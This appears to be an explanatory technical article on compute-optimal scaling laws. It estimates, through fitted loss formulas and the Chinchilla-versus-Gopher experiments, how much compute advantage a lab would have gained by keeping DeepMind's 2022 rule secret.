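# How much advantage a secret compute-optimal scaling law would have given an AI lab

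## The 2020 and 2022 rules for dividing training compute

A compute-optimal scaling law is a rule for dividing any given amount of training compute between the size of a language model and the amount of text it trains on, so that the model predicts text as well as that compute allows. In January 2020, OpenAI published the first such rule to be widely used. In March 2022, DeepMind, the London laboratory of Google's parent company, corrected it, concluding that models should be several times smaller and train on several times more text for the same compute. The correction is usually called Chinchilla, after the model DeepMind trained to test it.

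DeepMind published its 2022 rule. A lab that kept the rule secret would have trained better models with the same compute than competitors still following OpenAI's 2020 rule, until those competitors found the mistake themselves or heard about it.

### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model is a program that estimates how a text will continue. Software first splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. In Gopher, DeepMind's largest model before Chinchilla, a tokenizer turns the text into a sequence of integers, using a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token given the ones before it (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper behind the 2020 rule, reports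 about 1.4 tokens per word in its collection of web pages. D stands for the number of tokens a model processes in training.

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, a little at a time, to improve its predictions. A model's size is its number of parameters, N.

Both rules are meant only to minimize loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports the loss of a very large model, MT-NLG, during training: 3.15 after the first billion tokens, 2.31 after 12 billion and 1.85 at the end, after 270 billion. With natural logarithms, those figures mean that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 4 per cent, then 10, then 16. A model with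 lower loss is generally more capable, but not always. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* (2023), a technical essay on the DeepMind result, cites a case from Google's PaLM 2 report in which, of two models with the same training compute, the one with the higher loss did better on practical tests.

Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) that training takes. Kaplan and colleagues count it for the dense transformer, the standard design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Passing one token forward through the model takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working backwards through the model, to find how each parameter should change, costs about twice that, or 4N. The total is 6N per token, and for a whole training run

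C ≈ 6 × N × D.

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP. DeepMind's more detailed count gives 5.76 × 10²³. The approximation is good enough here because the differences that matter are factors of two or more.

A laboratory usually starts with a fixed compute budget, since it knows how many chips it has and for how many weeks. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* gives a small example in which 64 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running for a week at half their peak speed, perform 1.9 × 10²² operations. This costs about $43,000 if each chip costs $4 an hour. By the formula, that is enough computation to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 3.2 trillion tokens, one with 10 billion on 320 billion tokens, or one with 100 billion on only 32 billion tokens. Doubling the number of parameters halves the number of tokens. The best size is somewhere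 in between, because a model that is too small lacks the capacity to use so much text, and one that is too large gets too little training to use its capacity.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), the DeepMind paper behind the 2022 rule, states the problem as finding the N and D that minimise the loss L(N, D) among all pairs that use exactly C. The direct way to solve it for one value of C is an IsoFLOP sweep, in which researchers train models of different sizes with equal compute and pick the size with the lowest loss. Nobody does this at full scale, because a laboratory can normally train its largest model only once. Researchers instead run sweeps at small compute budgets, fit a curve through the best sizes and extend it to the large budget. An error in the curve's slope is hardly visible at the budgets they measured, but it grows with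 every further factor of ten in compute.

### What each rule prescribes

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as training compute to the power 0.73, and the number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues summarized this rule as meaning that a laboratory with 10 times the compute should build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times the tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also advised stopping training long before the model had learned all it could from its text, and summed up their view as "Big models may be more important than big data."

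The largest model in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the paper's rule to a model about the size of GPT-3 meant extrapolating roughly a hundredfold in size. The paper said the rule must eventually fail, because its equations contradicted each other at a training budget of about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP. It warned that this figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. MT-NLG, which finished training within two years of the paper's publication, used about that much compute.

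The 2022 rule is that model size and training tokens should grow in equal proportion as compute increases. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and used three methods to estimate the exponent relating the best model size to compute. They got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, against 0.73 in the 2020 rule. According to later work, the 2020 rule erred mainly because of how the small test runs were set up. Under the 2022 rule, a laboratory with 10 times the compute should build a model about 3.2 times larger and train it on about 3.2 times the tokens. If compute increases a thousandfold from a common starting point, the 2020 rule leads to a model about 155 times larger and the 2022 rule to one about 32 times larger, so the first model is nearly five times the size of the second.

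The 2022 rule also gives a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimate that a model with 1 billion parameters should train on 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion on 205 billion, and one with 175 billion on 3.7 trillion. This ratio is less certain than the finding that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. *Thoughts on Chinchilla* explains that the DeepMind paper claims generality only for the equal growth, and a laboratory with differently cleaned text might well find a best ratio somewhat above or below 20. That uncertainty is small compared with how far laboratories' ratios were from 20 at the time.

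| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND), FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| MT-NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
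| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

The parameter and token counts come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from them. A token does not represent the same amount of text in every row. AI21 Labs' *Announcing AI21 Studio and Jurassic-1 Language Models* describes a vocabulary of 250,000 items, including some whole phrases, so 300 billion Jurassic-1 tokens cover more text than 300 billion GPT-3 tokens. Adjusting for this would still leave Jurassic-1's 1.7 tokens per parameter far below Chinchilla's 20. Gopher and Chinchilla are the most useful pair to compare because, by DeepMind's count, they used the same compute and differed mainly in how it was divided between parameters and tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

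GPT-3, one of the four older models, followed the 2020 rule very closely. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) write in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that they relied on the OpenAI scaling analysis when they chose to train much larger models on many fewer tokens than was usual. One of their smaller models had almost ten times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier language model, but used about the same compute. The full GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. For that budget, Kaplan and colleagues' formula for data gives about 300 billion tokens, which is what OpenAI used.

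The others are less clear. OpenAI trained all eight GPT-3 models on 300 billion tokens, including the smallest, which had 125 million parameters, and DeepMind did the same with all six Gopher models. By 2021 the figure looks as much like a convention as the result of a calculation. The 2020 formula gives roughly 400 billion tokens for MT-NLG's compute budget, but its developers used 270 billion, which put them further from the 2022 rule than following the 2020 rule would have.

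### The compute-equivalent gain

Differences in loss between the two rules are hard to interpret, so researchers convert them into compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 5 × 10²³ FLOP to reach some loss and the new method needs 10²³, the gain is 5.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the measure for improvements that developers make after training. They add the improvement to a model trained with compute C, then ask how much training compute, C′, a model without it would need to perform as well. The gain is C′/C. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the measure to the two scaling rules. It instead starts with the loss that the old rule reaches on a given compute budget and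 calculates how much less compute the new rule needs to reach the same loss.

The direction of the comparison matters only if the gain varies with scale, as it does for these two rules. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat the gain as a function of compute. In their analysis, the two rules perform about equally well in the range that OpenAI tested in 2020 and diverge above it. Above that range, Davidson and colleagues' version gives the larger number for the same nominal budget, because it compares the new method with an old-method run that is bigger than the budget. Any figure for the gain from the 2022 rule should therefore be given with a budget.

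### The counterfactual

Suppose that from March 2022 one laboratory has the 2022 rule and keeps it secret, while its rivals continue to use the 2020 rule. The laboratories are alike in everything else, including chips, budgets, model designs, engineers, and access to text. Anything the first laboratory can do that its rivals cannot is therefore due to the 2022 rule.

To keep the rule secret, a lab would have to withhold more than the paper. If it released Chinchilla and disclosed the model's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, an attentive competitor could infer most of the rule from those two numbers. This counterfactual therefore assumes that the lab may sell access to its models but doesn't disclose their size or token count.

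A rival that kept the 2020 rule might have followed it strictly or just kept training on 300 billion tokens. With ten times GPT-3's training compute, the strict rule gives a model of about 960 billion parameters trained on 540 billion tokens, while the fixed token count gives 1.75 trillion parameters. The 2022 rule would have used the same compute for about 160 billion parameters and 3.2 trillion tokens. The secret gives a larger advantage over a rival with a fixed token count, and practice around 2021 was somewhere between that and the strict rule. Gundlach and colleagues caution that their estimate assumes developers followed first one rule and then the other, and that for many models outsiders don't know which recipe the developers used. The strict 2020 rule is the better baseline because it is well defined, but it probably understates the gain over some real competitors.

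The advantage depends on three quantities. One is the gain, measured in equivalent compute, at the budgets labs had in 2022 and soon afterwards. Fitted loss formulas and controlled training runs provide evidence about its size.

The advantage also depends on how long it takes rivals to get the rule. They might work it out themselves, or learn it from a departing employee, a conversation or a careless remark. How soon this happens depends on how much the necessary experiments cost, how many people had reason to run them, and how well laboratories keep secrets. A large gain does not necessarily last long, and it may even shorten the secret's life, since a competitor that sees a rival doing far better on similar hardware has a reason to look for the cause.

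While the rule stays secret, the value of the gain depends on money and on the lead, which is the time a rival needs to match what the holder can already train. A rival that quadruples its compute within a year makes up for a fourfold gain without learning the rule, so the lead can end before the secret does. The lead can also outlast the secret, because a rival that learns the rule still has to find the text and train the model. OpenAI's training collection for GPT-3 held about 500 billion tokens, but the 2022 rule would have required a trillion on the same budget. DeepMind's collection was larger, at over 2 trillion tokens, and Gopher had used about an eighth of it.

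Running a trained model takes roughly 2N operations per token, where N is the number of parameters, so a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters costs about a quarter as much to run for as long as it stays in service. The compute-equivalent gain does not include this saving.

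## Calculations of the gain from fitted loss formulas

DeepMind's 2022 paper contains a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters and training tokens. Anyone can use it to calculate the compute-equivalent gain for a model whose size and token count are public, without training anything. For the large models of 2020 to 2022, the calculation gives gains between 1.6 and 6.3, and a literal reading of the 2020 rule gives more than 10. Most of this spread comes from which version of the formula's constants is used and what the lab without the secret is assumed to have trained.

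### The loss formula and the best split of compute

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the final losses of their training runs with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and unlimited training text. It is above zero because the preceding text does not fully determine which word a writer will choose next. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The constants in the published paper are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the parameters cuts A/N^α by 21 per cent, and doubling the tokens cuts B/D^β by 18 per cent. The sum of these two terms is the reducible loss, R, the only part of the loss that a better-trained model can remove.

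To find the best model for a budget C, replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends on N alone, and set its derivative to zero. The result is

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

At the best split, in other words, 1 per cent more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1 per cent more tokens. If the right-hand side is larger, the model is too big for its text, and moving compute from parameters to tokens would help. Combining this condition with C = 6ND gives the size and token count directly:

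N_opt = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are close to each other, both exponents are close to one half, which is the 2022 rule.

Calculating the gain means solving the problem in the other direction. Take a model with a poor split, work out its reducible loss R, and look for the cheapest model with the same R. The condition for the best split fixes how much each term contributes: the parameter term must be β/(α+β) of R, and the data term α/(α+β). Therefore

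N* = [(α+β)A / (βR)]^(1/α)

D* = [(α+β)B / (αR)]^(1/β)

and the gain is ND/(N*D*). E drops out, because both models are predicting the same kind of text.

### Gopher as a worked example

With the published constants, Gopher's 280 billion parameters give a parameter term of 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 0.052, and its 300 billion tokens give a data term of 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 0.251. The two terms add up to a reducible loss of 0.303, and the total predicted loss is 1.99. The data term, which is the loss due to limited training text, makes up 83 per cent of the reducible loss. With the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, it would make up 55 per cent.

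Putting R = 0.303 into the formulas for N* and D* gives a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 1.31 trillion tokens. Training it takes 1.28 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with 5.04 × 10²³ for Gopher by the 6ND formula, so the gain is 3.9. This gain, like the others below that have no named source, is a new calculation from DeepMind's constants.

The 16-billion-parameter model's ratio of 80 training tokens per parameter looks wrong, because Chinchilla had 20 and two of DeepMind's three methods also pointed to about 20. The published constants imply that Chinchilla itself was too large and wasted about a sixth of its compute.

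### The corrected constants

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), from the research organization Epoch AI, found the cause. The team did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a scatter plot in DeepMind's paper, reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They then fitted the same formula to 240 of these points and got quite different constants.

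Besiroglu and colleagues traced the difference to two mistakes. First, DeepMind's paper rounded its constants too much. Comments in its source files give β as 0.2849, but the paper prints 0.28. Because D is so large, that small change raises the data term by about 13 per cent for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. Second, DeepMind's fitting software averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, and the smaller value caused the optimizer to stop before reaching the best fit. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this. The early stop also explains why the paper reported such narrow error ranges. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that it would have taken some 600,000 training runs to justify them.

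The next table applies all three sets of constants to Gopher.

| | Published | Unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Gopher's reducible loss | 0.303 | 0.274 | 0.182 |
| Share due to limited text | 83% | 81% | 72% |
| Size of the cheapest matching model | 16 billion | 23 billion | 47 billion |
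| Its training tokens | 1.31 trillion | 1.19 trillion | 0.89 trillion |
| Gain | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

All three versions predict nearly the same total loss for Gopher, between 1.97 and 2.00, but they differ in how much of it a better split could remove. The refit assigns more of the loss to E, which training cannot reduce. Its data term also falls faster as the amount of text grows, so a lab needs fewer extra tokens to make up for Gopher's shortage of data.

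The calculated gain is very sensitive to small differences in predicted loss because loss falls very slowly with compute. With the best split of compute between parameters and data, the compute needed to reach a reducible loss R is proportional to R^−(1/α + 1/β), which with the refit is R^−5.6. Cutting the reducible loss by a tenth therefore takes 1.8 times the compute. If the refit's predicted loss were right for well-proportioned models but 1 per cent too low for Gopher, the true gain would be 3.6. If it were 1 per cent too high for Gopher, the true gain would be 1.05, or almost nothing. An error that affected both kinds of model equally would matter much less.

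The refit is the best of the three sets of constants. For Gopher's compute, which DeepMind counted as 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, it gives an optimum of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, almost exactly matching Chinchilla. The unrounded constants give 40 billion parameters, the figure DeepMind reported for this method. The rounded constants printed in the paper give 32 billion, so they do not reproduce the paper's own result. Anyone who calculates the gain from those five rounded constants will get an answer about twice as high as it should be.

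The refit also has weaknesses. The colour scale limits the accuracy of each recovered loss to about 0.01, and the standard error of B is 1,293, more than half the estimate itself. The errors in the constants partly offset one another, so the predictions are more reliable than that error suggests. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with unexpectedly high losses, up to 70 per cent above those of models with similar compute. Those runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, below 0.4, and MT-NLG had only slightly more, at 0.5.

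### Gains for the large models of 2020 to 2022

The same calculation for four models gives the following. PaLM is a Google model with 540 billion parameters, trained on 780 billion tokens.

| Model | Compute (6ND), FLOP | Gain, published constants | Gain, unrounded | Gain, refit | Cheapest matching model, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.2 × 10²³ | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 41 billion parameters, 0.78 trillion tokens |
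| Gopher | 5.0 × 10²³ | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 47 billion parameters, 0.89 trillion tokens |
| MT-NLG | 8.6 × 10²³ | 6.3 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 51 billion parameters, 0.95 trillion tokens |
| PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 117 billion parameters, 2.1 trillion tokens |

Only Gopher was trained on the text that DeepMind used to fit the formula. For the other three, the table describes models of the same size and token count trained with DeepMind's methods on DeepMind's text, which is the right comparison for the counterfactual.

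MT-NLG has the largest gain because it had the fewest tokens per parameter. It used 70 per cent more compute than Gopher, but the refit predicts a loss only 0.005 lower. PaLM used eight times the compute of GPT-3, but its gain is about the same because Google trained it on 2.6 times as many tokens. A laboratory that used more text, for whatever reason, already had part of the benefit.

The matching model would also be cheaper to run because it would be smaller. A lab that held the secret could match Gopher with a model about a sixth of its size under the refit, or a seventeenth under the published constants. It could then sell the same quality of model at a much lower running cost, or instead spend its full budget on a better model than its rivals had. Even the refit's smaller reduction in size would be a large saving for a company with many customers.

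There is also some doubt about the formula itself. It adds the parameter term and the data term together, which assumes that extra text helps a large model exactly as much as a small one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, a study from Meta, tested this on two sets of training runs and found that it does not hold: increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. They proposed raising the sum to a power, k, so that

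L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

With k = 1 this is DeepMind's formula. The fits gave k between 0.31 and 0.45, and the simple sum made its largest errors, several per cent of the loss, where model size and the amount of training text were most out of proportion, as they are for Gopher and MT-NLG. An interaction in this direction would tend to make the simple sum underestimate the loss of a huge model trained on little text, so the true gain would be higher than the table shows.

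For the original DeepMind runs, however, Videau and colleagues found k to be about 0.77, and the extra exponent hardly improved the predictions. They suggest that differences in training settings explain part of the variation between datasets. These results are reassuring about the formula, but a gain calculated from it may not be accurate to the second digit. When they fitted the simple version to DeepMind's smaller models and used it to predict the largest, its average error was 1.2 per cent. An error of 1 per cent can be enough to double the gain or remove it, depending on where it falls. Runs that compare the two kinds of model directly, which the next section covers, are therefore more useful than refining the constants further.

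### Two published estimates

Two papers have estimated the gain from the 2022 rule as part of larger studies of progress in training methods. Both estimates are about 4, but they come from different methods and apply to very different budgets.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a 1.75-fold compute gain at the scale of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and a 4-fold gain at the scale of PaLM. According to its appendix, the researchers wrote one loss formula for the 2020 rule and another for the 2022 rule, then compared the compute budgets at which the two reach the same lowest loss. They chose PaLM as the upper end because Google had probably trained it before the 2022 rule was known.

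The trouble with this method is that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted their formulas separately, to different text, and the formulas have different shapes. OpenAI's is a pure power law, so its predicted loss keeps falling towards zero as compute grows, while DeepMind's can never go below E. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a forum post written two months after the DeepMind paper, plots both against compute and notes that they agree over a certain range and separate outside it. With the constants used for that plot, OpenAI's curve falls below DeepMind's at around 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At GPT-3's compute budget, OpenAI's formula predicts a loss of 1.76 and DeepMind's predicts 1.96.

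Read literally, this would mean that the 2022 rule makes models worse. Under the 2022 formula, reaching a loss of 1.76 would take far more compute than GPT-3 used. The difference arises because a power law was extended well beyond the models it was fitted to, not because of how anyone divided their compute. The researchers must have made the two formulas comparable somehow to arrive at a gain of 4, but the appendix gives neither the constants nor any adjustment. Their estimate is therefore hard to check and deserves less weight than a calculation that uses one formula throughout.

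Gundlach and colleagues avoid the problem. They take DeepMind's formula as the truth for everyone, and suppose that a laboratory following the 2020 rule chooses its N and D badly within it. For the 2020 rule they use

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

with C in FLOP. They put these values into DeepMind's formula, read off the loss, and find the budget at which a well-proportioned model would reach it. This is the same procedure as for Gopher, except that the misallocated model comes from a formula and not from an actual training run.

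At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023 compute, the gain is a factor of 3.7. They estimate that all the improvements they studied between 2012 and 2023 gave a total gain of a factor of 3,360. Replacing LSTMs, an older type of network, with transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the 2022 rule is the second largest contribution. They write that the rule's gain stays below a factor of 10 across much of the range of compute in current use.

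A budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP is on the trend for notable models in general, but it is only about a twenty-fourth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A laboratory likely to hold this secret would have had far larger budgets, and the same formula gives far larger gains at that scale. The gain passes 10 at about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly below GPT-3's budget, and reaches about 25 at PaLM's. The two papers' estimates for a model on PaLM's scale are therefore 4 and 25.

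Gundlach and colleagues also use DeepMind's published, rounded constants. With the refit and everything else unchanged, their 3.7 becomes 2.3.

### What the laboratory without the secret would have trained

With the published constants, the gain is 3.6 for PaLM as Google built it. The figure of 25 for the same budget uses the same constants, so the two figures differ only because they assume different misallocated models. The 2020 formula, as Gundlach and colleagues read it, gives a much more lopsided split between parameters and tokens than any laboratory used. For GPT-3's budget it gives 513 billion parameters and 102 billion tokens, or 0.2 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had 1.7.

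Part of the explanation is that C in Kaplan and colleagues' formula for model size is the least compute that could reach a given loss, which a lab would achieve only by training in very small batches. Practical runs use larger batches to finish sooner, and they need more compute. Gundlach and colleagues put all of the training compute, 6ND, into the formula, which gives a model with 7.7 billion parameters at 10²¹ FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues report 4.68 billion from the same formula and budget. Halving the compute before putting it into the formula gives 4.6 billion, so Hoffmann and colleagues very probably assumed that a practical run uses about twice the minimum.

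With the halved input, the 2020 formula gives 309 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens at GPT-3's budget. That is closer to what OpenAI did, though still a larger model trained on less text. The 2020 paper also has a separate formula for data, which gives the figure of about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3's budget. A lab could not follow both formulas at that budget, since training 513 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens would take nearly three times the compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* describes GPT-3 and PaLM, with 1.7 and 1.44 tokens per parameter, as close to what the 2020 rule recommends. For GPT-3, that is a fair description of the number of tokens but not of the model's size.

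The choice changes the gain by more than a factor of three (first three rows below). The last two rows are for ten times GPT-3's compute and use the two kinds of rival from the counterfactual.

| What the rival trains | Budget | Parameters | Training tokens | Gain, published constants | Gain, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as built | GPT-3's | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 2020 formula, half the compute as input | GPT-3's | 309 billion | 170 billion | 5.7 | 2.9 |
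| 2020 formula, all the compute as input | GPT-3's | 513 billion | 102 billion | 11 | 5.4 |
| GPT-3 expanded by the 2020 exponents | 10 × GPT-3's | 960 billion | 540 billion | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| GPT-3 expanded with tokens fixed | 10 × GPT-3's | 1.75 trillion | 300 billion | 14 | 5.8 |

The rows based on GPT-3 as built better estimate the secret's value, because the holder would have been competing with models that other laboratories actually trained, and no one trained a 513-billion-parameter model on 102 billion tokens. Applying the 2020 formula literally also takes the calculation down to 0.2 tokens per parameter, below the level at which Besiroglu and colleagues had to discard runs that the loss formula could not fit, so the resulting 5.4 and 11 are the least trustworthy figures in the table. Scaling up GPT-3 by the 2020 exponents starts from a real model and keeps the rule's growth rates,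 which are what laboratories took from it.

### Why the gain grows with scale

Small errors in the split between model size and training tokens waste little compute. With the refit, a model twice as large as it should be, trained on half the tokens, wastes a sixth of its compute, so a rival that gets the split right has a gain of 1.2. The gain rises quickly with larger errors, to 1.9 for a model four times too large, 4.2 for one eight times too large, and 11 for one sixteen times too large. In this formula, an error of a given size produces the same gain at any compute budget. Gopher, at about four times the best size, and MT-NLG, at about six, are in the range where the gain starts to rise steeply.

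The 2020 rule's error grows with the compute budget. Its exponent for model size is 0.73, while the refit's is 0.51, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the 2020 rule's model size to the refit's by 1.65. The two rules agree somewhere between 5 × 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, a budget tens of thousands of times smaller than GPT-3's. For the rival that scales up GPT-3 using the 2020 exponents, the gain rises from 1.6 at GPT-3's budget to 2.7 at ten times that budget.

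If compute rises tenfold and tokens grow only as C^0.27, the data term of the loss falls by 20 per cent, while the best split cuts the entire reducible loss by 34 per cent. As the rival's model grows, its parameter term becomes negligible, so its reducible loss falls at the slower rate of the data term. Using the published constants, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at very large budgets the gain grows roughly with the square root of compute, or about 3.2 times for every tenfold increase. The refitted constants give about 2.8 times. Real laboratories were still some way from reaching either limit.

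The 2022 rule becomes less certain at very large scale. Besiroglu and colleagues find that at 10²⁶ FLOP and above, DeepMind's data are consistent with an optimal ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. A laboratory with the secret would have known to train smaller models on more data, but would have had to run more experiments to find the exact ratio. An error of a factor of two in model size would have made little difference.

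The figures so far measure the compute that the law's holder would save in matching a rival's loss. The compute gap is larger when the rival tries to match the holder's loss. A laboratory that scaled up GPT-3 by the 2020 exponents would need about 2.2 times Chinchilla's compute to reach Chinchilla's loss according to the refit, or 5.4 times according to the published constants.

With the refitted constants, a rival that kept to 300 billion tokens would have needed 2.2 trillion parameters and 6.7 times Chinchilla's compute to match Chinchilla's loss. With the published constants, it could not have matched that loss at any model size, because the data term for 300 billion tokens (0.251) is larger than Chinchilla's entire reducible loss (0.247).

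## Experiments that compare models trained under the two rules

DeepMind directly tested the 2022 rule twice, once with two small models at 10²¹ FLOP and once with Chinchilla against Gopher at almost 600 times that budget. Both times, the smaller model trained on more text performed better. Neither test measured the compute-equivalent gain, because DeepMind gave both models in each pair the same compute and did not look for a model that matched the old one with less. Two later models, Meta's LLaMA-13B and MosaicML's MPT-30B, come closer to that measurement because they roughly matched GPT-3 with less compute, but their developers had also improved other things.

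### The small test at 10²¹ FLOP

Hoffmann and colleagues calculated the optimal model size under each rule for 10²¹ FLOP, about a three-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. The 2020 rule gave 4.68 billion parameters and their own analysis gave 2.86 billion, so they trained models with 4.74 billion and 2.80 billion. By the 6ND formula, this is enough compute to train the larger model on about 35 billion tokens and the smaller on about 60 billion, or about 7 and 21 tokens per parameter. Both models had the same batch size, peak learning rate and ratio of depth to width.

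The smaller model finished with the lower loss. DeepMind's paper plots both loss curves but doesn't give the final values, so the gap has to be estimated from the loss formula. With the published constants, the formula predicts a loss of 2.334 for the smaller model and 2.356 for the larger, a gap of 0.022. Besiroglu and colleagues' refit predicts a gap of only 0.009. Even that is probably more than chance, because when DeepMind trained five copies of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on different random samples of its text, the standard deviation of the final loss was under 0.003.

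The gap is equivalent to a factor of about 1.1 in compute with the refit and 1.3 with the published constants, somewhat below the 1.75 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives for GPT-2's scale. A small gain is expected because the models differ in size by a factor of only 1.7. The test supports the direction of the correction, but it provides little evidence of how much the secret law would have helped at GPT-3's budget.

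The IsoFLOP sweeps in the same paper add many more comparisons of this kind. They cover nine compute budgets, each with a clear best model size, and the researchers reached a similar conclusion on two other datasets, one of web pages and one of code. The largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Gopher's compute. Above that, DeepMind had only Gopher and Chinchilla to compare.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

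DeepMind tested Chinchilla on most of the tests it had used for Gopher, and the table shows some of the results. The first two rows measure the models' error in predicting text, so lower is better. The other rows show the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | What it measures | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | Perplexity on Wikipedia articles | 7.75 | 7.16 |
| The Pile, Common Crawl part | Bits per byte on web pages | 0.691 | 0.667 |
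| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0 | 67.5 |
| BIG-bench | Average of 62 varied tasks | 54.4 | 65.1 |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension, high school | 71.6 | 82.3 |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions, 5 examples | Factual questions from memory | 24.5 | 31.5 |
| TruthfulQA, no examples | Questions that invite common errors | 29.5 | 43.6 |
| Winogrande | Common sense: what a pronoun refers to | 70.1 | 74.9 |
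| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 79.3 | 83.7 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense: how a scene continues | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 81.8 | 81.8 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. Bits per byte is the loss per byte of text, so it can be used to compare models with different tokenizers. Chinchilla was better than Gopher at predicting text from each of the 19 parts of the Pile, a public collection of many kinds of text.

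On MMLU, Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects, the same in two, and worse in four: college mathematics, econometrics, moral scenarios and formal logic. Both models scored below 45 per cent in those four subjects, where guessing would score 25, so the losses may be partly noise. Chinchilla's overall score was above the 63.4 per cent that competitive forecasters had predicted for the best model in June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla was published. On BIG-bench, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four of the 62 tasks: those involving ambiguous headlines, dark humour, mathematical induction and logical arguments.

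Chinchilla's gains over Gopher were largest in reading comprehension and factual knowledge, and smallest in common sense. The two models tied on PIQA, where MT-NLG did very slightly better than both. AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1, trained with about half of Chinchilla's compute, predicted only two parts of the Pile better than Chinchilla did, mathematics problems and technical chat logs.

### What else differed between the two models

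DeepMind changed several other things between Gopher and Chinchilla. The most important was the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters to reduce errors. Gopher used Adam, and Chinchilla used AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay (a steady shrinking of the parameters) separately from the other adjustments. In DeepMind's tests with models of 417 million and 1.4 billion parameters, AdamW gave a lower final loss, though it only overtook Adam about 80 per cent of the way through training.

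Chinchilla's training also kept a more precise copy of the parameters, in 32-bit numbers, so that rounding was less likely to erase very small adjustments. DeepMind tested this change and AdamW together by training two models with 680 million parameters, and the one with the Chinchilla setup clearly beat the one with the Gopher setup. Because the two models were the same size, these changes must account for some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher.

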